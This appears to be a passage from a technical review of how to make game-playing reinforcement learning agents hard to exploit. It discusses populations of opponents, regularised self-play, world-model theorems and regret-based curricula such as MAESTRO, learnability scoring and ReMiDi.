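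The Car Tag evaluation tested policies against human-designed policies and policies produced by the other methods. This measures how well the tested policies perform against opponents they did not train with, but none of those opponents had trained specifically to beat them. The archive is a promising source of varied opponents, but the experiment does not show whether an agent trained against them would be harder to exploit.

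*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly with held-out opponents. The game is Core War, in which short programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. The language model GPT-4.1 mini rewrites warriors, and MAP-Elites keeps the best one for each combination of memory use and number of parallel threads. The goal in each round is to find a new warrior that does well in a battle with all the previous winners.

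As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the resulting specialists defeated or tied 96.3% of the human warriors, but a single specialist defeated or tied 27.9% on average. Training against one opponent had produced warriors that usually lost to the others, as simple self-play can.

They then ran the full method from 96 different starting points and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors. The share of human-written warriors that a winner defeated or tied rose over the rounds. One of the best winners defeated 80.13% of them and defeated or tied 84.54%. Training against up to ten past winners instead of only the latest one cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

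This is good evidence of robustness to unseen opponents, as measured by average performance. It is weaker evidence that the size of the population was responsible, because the average also rose when each warrior trained against only its immediate predecessor. The human authors also wrote their programs without knowing which warriors they would face. That matters because the specialists in the baseline together defeated 89.1% of the human warriors outright, so most of those programs had a weakness that a modest search could find. A similar search against the final Digital Red Queen warriors would test their worst-case performance.

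*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on which opponents to keep. The method alternates between two sides, for example cats and mice. It freezes a set of cats, searches for many different mice that do well against each cat, and then picks some of those mice as opponents for the next generation of cats. An earlier version picked mice that behaved differently from one another. But a mouse's behaviour depends on the cat chasing it, and two mice can move differently while posing the same problem for the cats.

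The new method has every mouse play every cat, then ranks the cats for each mouse by how well that mouse does against them. If one mouse does best against fast cats and another against patient cats, the method can keep both because they pose different problems. It treats mice with the same ranking as duplicates and tends to keep the stronger one. In Pong and two chasing games, choosing opponents this way produced better and more varied strategies than the earlier version did.

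Anne and colleagues score each variant in a tournament against the others, so their comparison includes opponents from separate searches. However, they aim to map the possible ways of winning, which they distinguish from self-play's search for the most robust solution. Their results support using the method to generate opponents, but provide little evidence about how robust an agent trained against those opponents would be.

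### Strong play without a population

The case for populations assumes that self-play alone will go in circles or settle into exploitable habits. Regularised self-play tackles that problem within a single agent. Rudolph and colleagues describe one such method, magnetic mirror descent, which picks each new policy π to maximise

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

Here q(A) is the expected score of action A, and KL measures how much two policies differ. The first term favours actions that score well. The second pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, often one that chooses actions at random, and the third keeps each update small.

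A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25. When it plays a copy of itself, rock scores 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. With η = 1 and no pull towards ρ, the next policy is about 49% rock, 32% paper and 19% scissors. It plays more paper, but so much less scissors that its exploitability rises to 0.30. Adding the pull, with α = 1 and a uniformly random ρ, makes the next policy about 41% rock, 33% paper and 26% scissors, and exploitability falls to 0.16. This example favours the method because random play is the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. In most games it is not, so the pull has to weaken as training goes on.

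Widely used policy gradient methods have similar terms, and they did better than PSRO in a large comparison by Rudolph and colleagues. The comparison used five games, which were liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings for each method on every game, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds. PSRO did poorly in three games. In a fourth, a hidden version of Hex, it sometimes found an exact equilibrium but failed on other seeds with the same settings. It also did badly in direct matches against the policy gradient methods.

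The comparison has limits that particularly affect PSRO. Every run stopped after ten million steps, which PSRO has to divide among many best responses. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original 2017 algorithm, although dozens of variants exist and new ones keep appearing, including *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026). They had also predicted the result, so they published all their runs for others to check. Still, training against a population should give an advantage in exact exploitability, and PSRO did not show one.

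Some recent agents suggest that this result extends to much larger games. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 ways. An earlier project cost millions of dollars and did not reach the level of the best human players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained an agent called Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars by regularised self-play, without a league or an average over past policies. Training starts with strong regularisation and large updates and gradually reduces both. During a game, a second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos plays out moves from many such guesses, then makes one more regularised update before choosing a move.

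Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, lost one and drew four. The match was also a modest test of exploitability, because it lasted three weeks, Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for every win or draw. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

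*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result for an online strategy game with hidden information. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In a conference abstract on the same work, Straka and Schmid list population-based self-play among the components they could drop.

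These agents show that superhuman play does not require a population, even in games with much hidden information, but they do not rule out weaknesses in self-play. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the regularisation too quickly made the agent's play too predictable and often easy to exploit. Ataraxos and the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues are also not fully independent evidence, because four people worked on both. A human with 20 games to find a flaw is a much weaker adversary than a network trained for 50 million timesteps, which was enough to beat even the agents that Czempin and Gleave had trained against 80 opponents.

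## Why might training on many games make an agent harder to beat at each one?

Open-ended learning gives an agent new rules and goals as well as new opponents. The benefit of new rules and goals is less obvious than that of new opponents, since a Go player who takes up chess does not become harder to beat at Go. There are four independent arguments that they help.

### Unfamiliar positions

Self-play rarely tests an agent outside familiar positions. A new map, starting point or goal puts the agent in positions that its usual play would not reach. This makes the agent harder to beat only if the new positions resemble ones that an opponent could force in the original game, and if the network applies what it learned from them to that game.

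Samvelyan ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether varied training makes agents harder to beat. He used a method called MAESTRO to train agents against a population of co-players on randomly generated levels of laser tag and car racing. The agents then played specialists that had trained directly on the test levels, which the MAESTRO agents had never seen. Averaged over four laser tag arenas and three Formula 1 tracks, the MAESTRO agents did significantly better. But MAESTRO also picks levels and opponents for their difficulty, so the result can't be attributed to variety alone. A stricter test would train new adversaries against both kinds of agent on the specialist's own level. If the adversaries learned to beat the MAESTRO agent as quickly as they learned to beat the specialist, varied training would not have made the agent more robust in that game.

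### Shortcuts that stop working

An agent may earn its reward through a shortcut that happens to work in one game. One argument for training on many games is that the shortcut fails so often across them that only a general skill keeps earning reward.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) tested this with a simulated mouse that earns reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the corner worked as well as going to the cheese. In the rest, the cheese was elsewhere, and going to the corner no longer worked as well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of this second kind of maze from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on that kind.

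With random sampling, agents kept using the shortcut until about 10% of the training mazes revealed it. The threshold was similar in a game with keys and chests, and about 1% in a game where the cheese usually sat on a dish. The agents had seen an enormous number of different mazes, but most of that variety did nothing to discourage them from using the shortcut.

A theorem in the same paper explains why. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, revealing levels make up a share α of training, and training stops once the average score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that follows the shortcut everywhere can still count as fully trained. An agent within 0.01 of the best average could therefore ignore the cheese in 1% of mazes.

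The XLand agents learned some general skills. Stooke and colleagues describe agents that try things out until they recognise a rewarding state, and that tag any player holding an object relevant to their own goal, regardless of what that player intends. These behaviours help in many games but are optimal in only a few. An opponent might also exploit the tagging habit by using the object as bait.

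### Working out the game and the rival

An agent that plays only one game can store its strategy in the network's weights, but an agent that can't know its next game or opponent in advance has to work out part of its strategy during play. XLand players, for example, see their own goals but not their co-players' goals, so they must infer what an opponent wants from its behaviour. An agent with this skill might notice that an opponent is playing strangely and adjust.

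Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that some inference of this kind is unavoidable for a successful agent. Take two environments that differ in a way the agent cannot see. Both lead to the same visible situation, but each requires a different action there. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive with different contents in its memory. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the two distributions of memory contents must differ by at least

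1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g)

Here ε is how far the agent's total score may fall short of the best, ρ is the chance that good play reaches the situation, and g is the number of points lost by a wrong action there. The factor γᵗ discounts later rewards. Suppose good play always reaches the situation, a mistake loses 1 point, the agent falls at most 0.1 short, and discounting is negligible. The memories must then differ by at least 0.8. If good play reaches the situation in only one game in ten, the bound drops to zero and the agent need not remember anything.

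The theorem concerns agents that already succeed, and does not show that broad training produces them. An experimenter could check whether an agent relies on inference by wiping its memory or swapping its co-player halfway through a game. If the wipe did not worsen its play, or it played the same way after the swap, the third argument would not apply to it. A rival that imitates a familiar style and then switches is a harder case, because the agent can draw the wrong conclusions from the rival's behaviour.

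### Faster repair

The fourth argument is that a broad agent already has many useful skills, so it may need only a little further training to deal with a new opponent that beats it. Brief fine-tuning helped the XLand agents on new tasks in much the same way. Broad training would then make an agent easier to repair rather than harder to beat the first time, and this helps only if the developers notice the losses and can retrain the agent before those losses matter.

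Training an agent to fix a weakness in one environment can make it worse in others. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together. Each agent practised with a copy of itself in kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10^17 layouts. Further training in a single kitchen made the agents better at working with unfamiliar partners there, but worse in new kitchens.

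Researchers could test the argument in a competitive game by fine-tuning a broad agent and a narrow one against the same adversary, counting how many games each needs to recover, and then attacking both with new adversaries. The argument would fail if the broad agent recovered no sooner, or if each fix introduced another weakness.

### What the world-model theorems prove

All four arguments rest on the idea that an agent trained on many games learns how its world works instead of memorising what to do. Two theorems from DeepMind researchers make part of this idea precise.

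Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider changes to the environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. To keep making good decisions without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. In general, they prove that an agent with low regret after every change in a large set must have learned an approximate causal model, which predicts what happens when something interferes with any part of the environment. For small regret, the error in the model grows in proportion to the regret. The proof makes four main assumptions:

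- The agent copes with interference in every variable of the environment.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- At least some changes alter the best decision.
- The agent's decision affects its score but not the environment, as when a doctor's diagnosis leaves the disease as it was.

The last assumption rules out almost every game. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and apply their method to environments with several agents.

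In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. They also assume that the agent does not randomise and that, for every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

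The proof shows how to read a model of the environment off such an agent's choices. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 70% of the time. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways, and its first action commits it to one of them: that the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent chooses "more" when k is 50 and "at most" when k is 90. It switches at around 70, which reveals the probability. If P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ is the estimate, then

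|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, the error is at most about 0.05 when n = 201 and the agent is perfect. The result doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step, because they can act perfectly without such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to environments that agents see only in part. Both extensions matter for games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, only a randomised policy is safe.

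None of this implies that a broad agent is hard to exploit. The theorems show that a competent agent has a model, but the case for breadth depends on varied training making an agent robust. Richens and Everitt note that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model but doesn't guarantee that it will. Having a model is not enough either, since the Go programs that lost to weak opponents search ahead using the exact rules of Go.

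The 2025 theorem treats a co-player as part of the environment only if its policy never changes, so it does not cover an adversary trained later. The 2024 theorem allows the environment to change but assumes the agent knows what the change is, whereas an agent facing an adversary is not told its strategy. Richens and colleagues also show that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Training on new goals may therefore not teach an agent everything it needs against a new opponent.

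The theorems guarantee almost nothing about rare events. If an outcome has a probability of one in a billion, the error bound for n = 201 is more than 3,000 times that probability, so the agent could treat the outcome as impossible. Reducing the bound below the true probability would require goals with about two billion sub-goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, derives a similar model from low average regret, but also guarantees its accuracy only on average. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must learn distinctions its tasks never test.

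### One game in a billion

Most of the evidence for breadth concerns average scores, whereas an adversary looks for the worst case. Suppose an agent has a weakness that appears in one random game in a billion, and the agent trains on 100 million random games. The chance that it meets the weakness at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^100,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If a weakness appears by chance in one of every billion games, an agent would need to play about three billion games to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, and a single loss would probably not change the agent's policy much. If the agent loses a full point whenever the weakness appears, its average score falls by a billionth of a point, which no ordinary evaluation would detect. But an adversary that knows how to steer the game into the weakness can win the point every time.

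The calculation treats the weakness as isolated. Practice in similar positions might remove it even if the agent never encounters it, as the argument from unfamiliar positions predicts. An attacker that plays at random has the same odds of finding the weakness as the agent does. Adversaries do better because they see the result of every game and can build on small gains, but they could also miss a weakness if no partial successes lead up to it.

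### The cost of breadth

When one network trains on many games, they must share its limited weights and training budget. If 100 million training matches are spread evenly over a million games, each game gets only 100 matches. How much this hurts performance depends on how much the games have in common.

Jha and colleagues trained agents to play Overcooked, giving every method three billion steps of training. Agents trained on many kitchens worked better with unfamiliar artificial partners than single-kitchen specialists did, even in the specialists' own kitchens, which the broadly trained agents had never seen. With human partners, however, the best specialist method scored higher in both kitchens tested. All the kitchens had the same rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much performance an agent might lose by training on games as different as Go and laser tag. Training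 networks of several sizes on growing sets of games, and measuring their exploitability in one of those games, would test for that loss more directly.

### New rules and hostile opponents

An agent can learn to play under many different rules and still be easy to exploit for an opponent that studies it. For example, an agent might train on thousands of one-move games with different payoffs, always against an opponent that moves at random. Its best response in each game is the move with the highest average payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves average zero against this opponent, so the agent may settle on always playing rock. It would then be as exploitable as a player can be, despite having the best possible average score in every training game.

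The best evidence that practice on new games helps with new co-players also comes from Jha and colleagues, who found that training with one partner in many kitchens prepared an agent for strangers better than training with many partners in one kitchen. But Overcooked is a cooperative game, in which the partner shares the agent's goal. Jha and colleagues also point out that self-play in a cooperative game stops producing new experience once the two copies settle on a convention, whereas competing copies keep trying to exploit each other. Varying the game may therefore add less in competitive settings, where self-play already produces more new experience. XLand partly answers this objection because it varies the co-players as well as the rules, but none of those co-players has trained against the finished agent.

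### Searching instead of sampling

The one-in-a-billion arithmetic assumes that training games are random. Defenders of breadth can reply that training can search for tasks with high regret and present them more often. If the search made the weakness appear in one game in a million, the agent would meet it about 100 times in 100 million games. Stooke and colleagues found that adjusting the tasks to the agent worked better than sampling them uniformly.

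Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal search would remove the shortcut problem. If the agent could see everything relevant about a level, and training brought its worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, it would score within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels, however rare they had been in training. In their experiments, agents trained with any of the search methods overcame the corner shortcut when only 1% of mazes revealed it, compared with about 10% for agents trained with random sampling.

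These methods also failed when revealing levels became too rare. A method that only replays levels can't favour one it has never drawn, so it would still have only a 9.5% chance of finding the weakness in 100 million random games. Methods that also edit levels can do better. One succeeded when its edits could create revealing levels, even though the original training levels included none. But a search also requires the best achievable score to be known. In the keys-and-chests game, the same method had to estimate this score from the agent's own best results, and it did worse than random sampling.

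MAESTRO extends the search to pairs of levels and opponents. Samvelyan proves that if such training reached equilibrium in a fully observable two-player zero-sum game, the agent would play a Nash equilibrium policy on every level, so no opponent could exploit it. But reaching equilibrium requires finding the combination of level and opponent that is worst for the agent. This is much like computing an exact best response, which is already infeasible for Go on a single board.

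## How are the next game and the next opponent chosen?

In most games, it is infeasible to find the exact combination of level and opponent on which the agent performs worst, but training can still search for combinations on which it performs badly. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze with its walls and goal in particular places. Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods that automate the search by choosing training environments to suit the agent's current abilities. Researchers call the algorithm that chooses levels the teacher and the agent the student, although the teacher is often little more than a scoring rule and a list of levels.

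### Random, hardest or highest regret

The simplest teacher picks levels at random, which researchers call domain randomisation. Other teachers pick the level where the student scores lowest, or the level with the highest regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the student's score.

| Maze | Student's average score | Best possible score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already solved | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
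| Solvable but not yet mastered | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Impossible, with the goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the teacher chooses mazes at random, the student learns nothing from two thirds of its training. Choosing the maze with the lowest score is worse, because the teacher picks the impossible maze every time and the student never improves. If the teacher instead chooses the maze with the highest regret, it picks the one useful maze. Once the student averages 0.9 on that maze, the regret there falls to 0.1 and a harder maze has the highest regret, so the difficulty rises without anyone scheduling it.

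### The minimax-regret guarantee

If the teacher's payoff is the student's regret, the two are playing a zero-sum game. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the standard result. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, the student's policy π is one that achieves

min over π of max over θ of [ U(best policy for θ, θ) − U(π, θ) ]

where θ is a level and U is the expected score. In other words, no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. If some level had more regret than the ones the teacher was using, the teacher would gain by switching to it, so at equilibrium there is no such level. When a single policy can play perfectly on every level, the guarantee means zero regret everywhere.

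The guarantee applies only if training reaches an equilibrium. A finite game always has one, but a neural network and its teacher may never reach it.

Most practical teachers also have to search for high-regret levels by trial and error. A common method, Prioritised Level Replay, generates random levels, estimates the student's regret on each, and stores the highest-scoring ones in a buffer for training. Its stricter version trains the student only on levels from the buffer. A later method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. (XLand's designers used hand-made rules to filter tasks instead.)

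### Choosing the level and the opponent together

In a competitive game, the difficulty of a level depends on the opponent. An arena with nowhere to hide is most dangerous against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be harder against a defensive one. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a student's regret against three opponents on four levels.

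| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that chooses the level and the opponent separately picks level 3 and opponent C, which have the highest average regret. The student's regret on that pair is 0.4. Regret is highest, at 0.6, on level 1 with opponent A, even though that level and that opponent each have below-average regret overall. Samvelyan and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured a trained student on 16 random levels against every opponent in its population.

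MAESTRO therefore searches over pairs. It repeats the following steps:

1. **Pick an opponent.** The opponents are frozen earlier copies of the student. Each has its own buffer of up to 1,000 levels, stored with the student's estimated regret against that opponent. MAESTRO favours the opponent whose buffer contains the highest regret of all. With the published settings and a population of ten, that opponent gets 91% of the games and each of the others gets 1%.
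2. **Pick a level.** Half the time, MAESTRO draws a level from that opponent's buffer, mostly by regret but also favouring levels it has not used recently. Otherwise it generates a random one.
3. **Play.** The student learns only from games on stored levels. A game on a new level just serves to estimate regret, and the level enters the buffer if the estimate is high enough.
4. **Add an opponent.** After many games, a frozen copy of the student joins the population with an empty buffer.

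The separate buffers and frozen opponents keep the regret estimates usable. In plain self-play, the opponent changes with every update, so a stored estimate would soon refer to an opponent that no longer exists. MAESTRO keeps a population, as PSRO does, but trains a single policy throughout. With only one level to choose from, it becomes a version of AlphaStar's opponent rule that uses regret instead of the chance of losing.

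MAESTRO includes a proof that training leads to Nash equilibrium play if it reaches equilibrium. The proof covers only the levels the teacher still uses, and it assumes that the opponent causing the most regret is also the one that holds the student to its lowest score. These can be different opponents, because regret also counts points the student could have scored against an easy opponent but didn't. In the game below, both players move at the same time, and the numbers are the student's scores.

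| Student's move | Opponent offers a prize on the left | Opponent offers a prize on the right | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | −3 |

The safe policy is to play left every time, which never scores below −1. But the largest regrets come from missed prizes, so the student minimises its worst regret by playing left and right equally often. It then averages −2 against the attacker, so its exploitability is 1. Low regret therefore does not guarantee low exploitability, although MAESTRO's real opponents are copies trained to win and may rarely offer such prizes.

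### Laser tag and car racing

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on two games. In laser tag, each player sees a 5×5 patch of the grid in front of it. The game ends when one player hits the other, and the shooter gets 1 point while the target gets −1. The training arenas ranged from 5×5 to 15×15, with walls covering up to half their area. In the racing game, two cars drive a lap of a random track, and the first car to reach each stretch of track earns twice as many points for it as the second. Both cars can earn points, so racing isn't strictly zero-sum and the theory doesn't cover it.

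The six rival methods combined two ways of choosing levels with three ways of choosing opponents. Levels were chosen at random or by Prioritised Level Replay. Opponents were chosen by plain self-play, a uniform random draw from past copies, or AlphaStar's rule. Each method produced ten laser tag agents, which took about seven days each to train on one graphics processor, and five racing agents, which took about 15 days each. The agents then played each other on human-designed levels that none had trained on. Each pair of methods played 6,500 games across 13 laser tag arenas and 2,625 races across 21 Formula 1 tracks.

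MAESTRO had the highest average return in both tournaments. The self-play methods led early in laser tag because they updated the student more often, but MAESTRO soon overtook them. In racing, MAESTRO beat all six rivals and spent less time on the grass. It learned more slowly and produced less robust agents when it chose opponents at random or by AlphaStar's rule, so choosing them by regret seems to have contributed to the result.

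The laser tag arenas used for training also gained more walls over time. They grew larger at first, then shrank once the population contained skilled opponents. The smaller arenas forced the players to meet sooner.

None of the tournament opponents had trained to beat the MAESTRO agents, so these results measure average performance and not the worst case.

### When the regret estimates are wrong

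Computing true regret would require knowing the best possible score for every pair of level and opponent, so MAESTRO used two substitutes. Both depend on the student's value function, a learned prediction of its own future score. Maximum Monte Carlo, used in laser tag, is the highest score the student has achieved on the level minus the predicted score, averaged over the episode. Positive value loss, used in racing, measures how far results exceed the predictions, ignoring shortfalls.

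Such estimates of regret can be too low or too high. If a student has never solved a solvable maze and expects to score 0, Maximum Monte Carlo gives 0 − 0 = 0, although the true regret is 1. If the student always solves another maze but expects to score only 0.7, the estimate is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, although the true regret is 0.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot navigates to a goal using laser range readings. Using an agent trained with Prioritised Level Replay, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over ten bands of its success rate. If the agent solves a solvable level with probability p, its regret is roughly 1 − p, so a good estimate should fall as success rises. Maximum Monte Carlo instead rose slightly with success, and positive value loss was so noisy that it ranked many solved levels alongside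 useful ones. As a result, much of the training went to levels the agent had already mastered.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, since a robot that sees little of its surroundings cannot predict its score well. In a version of JaxNav with several robots, methods using these estimates did no better than random choice.

Their experiments did not include MAESTRO, but it uses the same formulas, and its players also see only part of the level. The pairs it favoured may therefore not have had the highest regret. If so, its tournament results show that a rough score can produce a useful curriculum, but they are weaker evidence for maximising regret itself.

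Rutherford and colleagues propose scoring levels by "learnability" instead:

learnability = p(1 − p)

Here p measures how often the student has a success to learn from, and 1 − p measures how much room it has to improve. For the three mazes in the first table, learnability is 0, 0.16 and 0, so this rule also picks the useful maze. The rule needs no value function or knowledge of the best possible score. With the default settings, the method tries the student on 5,000 random levels after every 50 rounds of training and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training levels come from this set and the other half are random.

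To measure robustness, each agent was tested on 10,000 randomly generated solvable levels, then tested again on the levels where it did worst, in case the first results were bad luck. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success across all levels, but agents trained on learnable levels did better on their worst levels. Agents trained this way also did better than those trained with existing methods on their worst levels in Minigrid, a set of simple mazes, and XLand-Minigrid, a grid-based relative of XLand.

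In the single-robot tests, the only method to match learnability was an idealised one that used 1 − p as its score and drew only solvable levels. This suggests that regret itself is a good guide and that the problem lies in the usual estimates of it. The idealised method did badly when it could also draw unsolvable levels, because an unsolvable level has p = 0 and so gets the highest score.

Learnability has its own weakness as a way to choose opponents. If an adversary beats the agent every time, p and learnability are both 0, so the teacher does not select the opponent the agent most needs to practise against. If that adversary is beatable, true regret would be at or near its maximum. The formula also applies only to tasks that end in either success or failure, and Rutherford and colleagues tested it only in environments that behave predictably.

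### When regret cannot be reduced

A teacher with perfect regret scores can still get stuck. Beukman and colleagues give the example of a T-shaped maze whose goal is at the end of the left or right arm, with nothing to show the student which. The correct arm earns 1 and the wrong one −1. Guessing earns 0 on average, while a student that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so regret is 1 on both versions of the maze. Always turning left would remove the regret on one version but raise it to 2 on the other.

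Now suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Regret on these mazes can't exceed 0.9, so the teacher always chooses T-mazes and the student never learns to solve the ordinary ones. The minimax-regret guarantee still holds, since the worst-case regret is as low as it can be.

Beukman and colleagues reproduced this in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On some levels the student can see which lever is correct, and the stakes are 1 point. On others it can't, and the stakes are 10 points. Guessing on the hidden levels leaves a regret of about 19.7, while regret on the visible levels is never more than 2. A student trained by a teacher with exact regret scores spent almost all its time on the hidden levels, and it chose more or less at random even when it could see the correct lever.

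Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains in rounds. After the student has had time to minimise its worst regret, ReMiDi freezes the student's behaviour in the situations that arise on the highest-regret levels. A new teacher then chooses only levels that the student can tell apart from those. Beukman and colleagues prove that, if each round reaches equilibrium, the original guarantee still holds and worst-case regret on the remaining levels never rises. With ReMiDi, the student always pulled the correct lever when it was visible. In a simulated walking task that also contained unguessable levels, a four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with ordinary regret-based training.

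Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to cause stalling, and they note that stalling has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that noisy regret estimates keep the teacher from settling on levels where the student can't improve. More accurate estimates could therefore make stalling more common.

Opponents are a likely source of regret that a student cannot reduce. Suppose the student plays one throw of rock-paper-scissors against a stranger who always plays rock, always plays paper or always plays scissors. The best reply earns 1, but every policy averages 0 across the three possible strangers, so average regret is 1 whatever the student does. A regret-maximising teacher could keep choosing this game over others in which the student still had something to learn. In a longer match, the student could discover the stranger's habit and avoid most of the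 regret.

### Can training be made to converge?

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, tackle the condition that training must reach equilibrium. Their teacher has a fixed list of levels and adjusts the probability yᵢ of choosing each one. If x stands for the weights of the student's network and sᵢ(x) for its regret on level i, the problem is

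min over x, max over y of Σ yᵢ sᵢ(x) + αH(y)

H(y) is the entropy of the teacher's choices, which is largest when all levels are equally likely, and α sets the term's weight. The term gives the teacher exactly one best reply to any student, and that reply changes smoothly as the student learns. Without it, the teacher could put all its probability on one level and then jump to another. Monette and colleagues prove that training with this term converges if the teacher learns much faster than the student and the network meets certain smoothness conditions.

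The result is weaker than a Nash equilibrium over all possible policies. It guarantees that training will at some point produce a student that no small change would noticeably improve, but a very different student might do better. The guarantee also requires the true regret on every listed level. Applying it to MAESTRO would mean treating each pair of level and frozen opponent as one entry in the list, but the proof does not cover a list that grows as new opponents join.

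Unlike the version in the proof, the working version uses a standard learning algorithm and, in most tests, replaces low-scoring levels during training. It beat earlier methods on two of three single-agent benchmarks. In Minigrid, where true regret can be computed, the regret-based version did much better than any other method on the worst levels. But in XLand-Minigrid, the improvement appeared only when Monette and colleagues replaced regret with learnability, for which they have no convergence proof.

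### Language models as level designers

A teacher of this kind can choose only levels that its generator can produce. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) loosens this limit by having a language model, GPT-5.2, write new environments as Python code. The model also writes the policies as code, so there is no policy network to train.

In each round, the language model writes several variants of the current policy, and COvolve keeps the one that does best in the newest environment. It then runs every policy in every environment for 100 episodes and uses the success rates to compute an equilibrium mixture of policies, as PSRO does for opponents. The model then writes several variants of the environment, and COvolve keeps the one in which the mixture does worst.

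Mixing the old and new policies protects against forgetting. Suppose the old policy succeeds 90% of the time in the old environment and 10% in the new one, while the new policy succeeds 20% of the time in the old environment and 90% in the new one. Using only the new policy gives a worst-case success rate of 20%. Using the new policy in a random 53% of episodes and the old one in the rest gives a success rate of about 53% in both environments.

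COvolve chooses environments by low score instead of regret, so it would always choose an impossible one. Hand-written checks prevent this by rejecting environments that have no solution. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest using regret in future work.

The COvolve experiments covered grid mazes, navigation around obstacles and simulated city driving. Later mazes had locked doors whose keys had to be collected in the right order, and later roads were full of drivers who braked abruptly or ran red lights. In all three settings, the language model failed when it had to write a policy for the hardest environment without going through the intermediate ones first.

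Sygkounas and colleagues then compared the equilibrium mixture with the latest policy alone and with an even mixture of all policies. The table shows average scores, out of a maximum of 1, in environments that COvolve had not produced.

| Test environment | Latest policy | Even mixture | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
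| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in an unfamiliar town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The even mixture did badly because it often drew an early policy that could not handle the task. The equilibrium mixture's advantage over the latest policy is much less certain. The two tied in every maze, and the driving result comes from only two runs, whose scores varied by 0.05 to 0.09. The test mazes had at most one locked door and were easier than the ones COvolve had produced. The mixture's advantage was clearer in the training environments, where the latest policy often did worse on the older ones.

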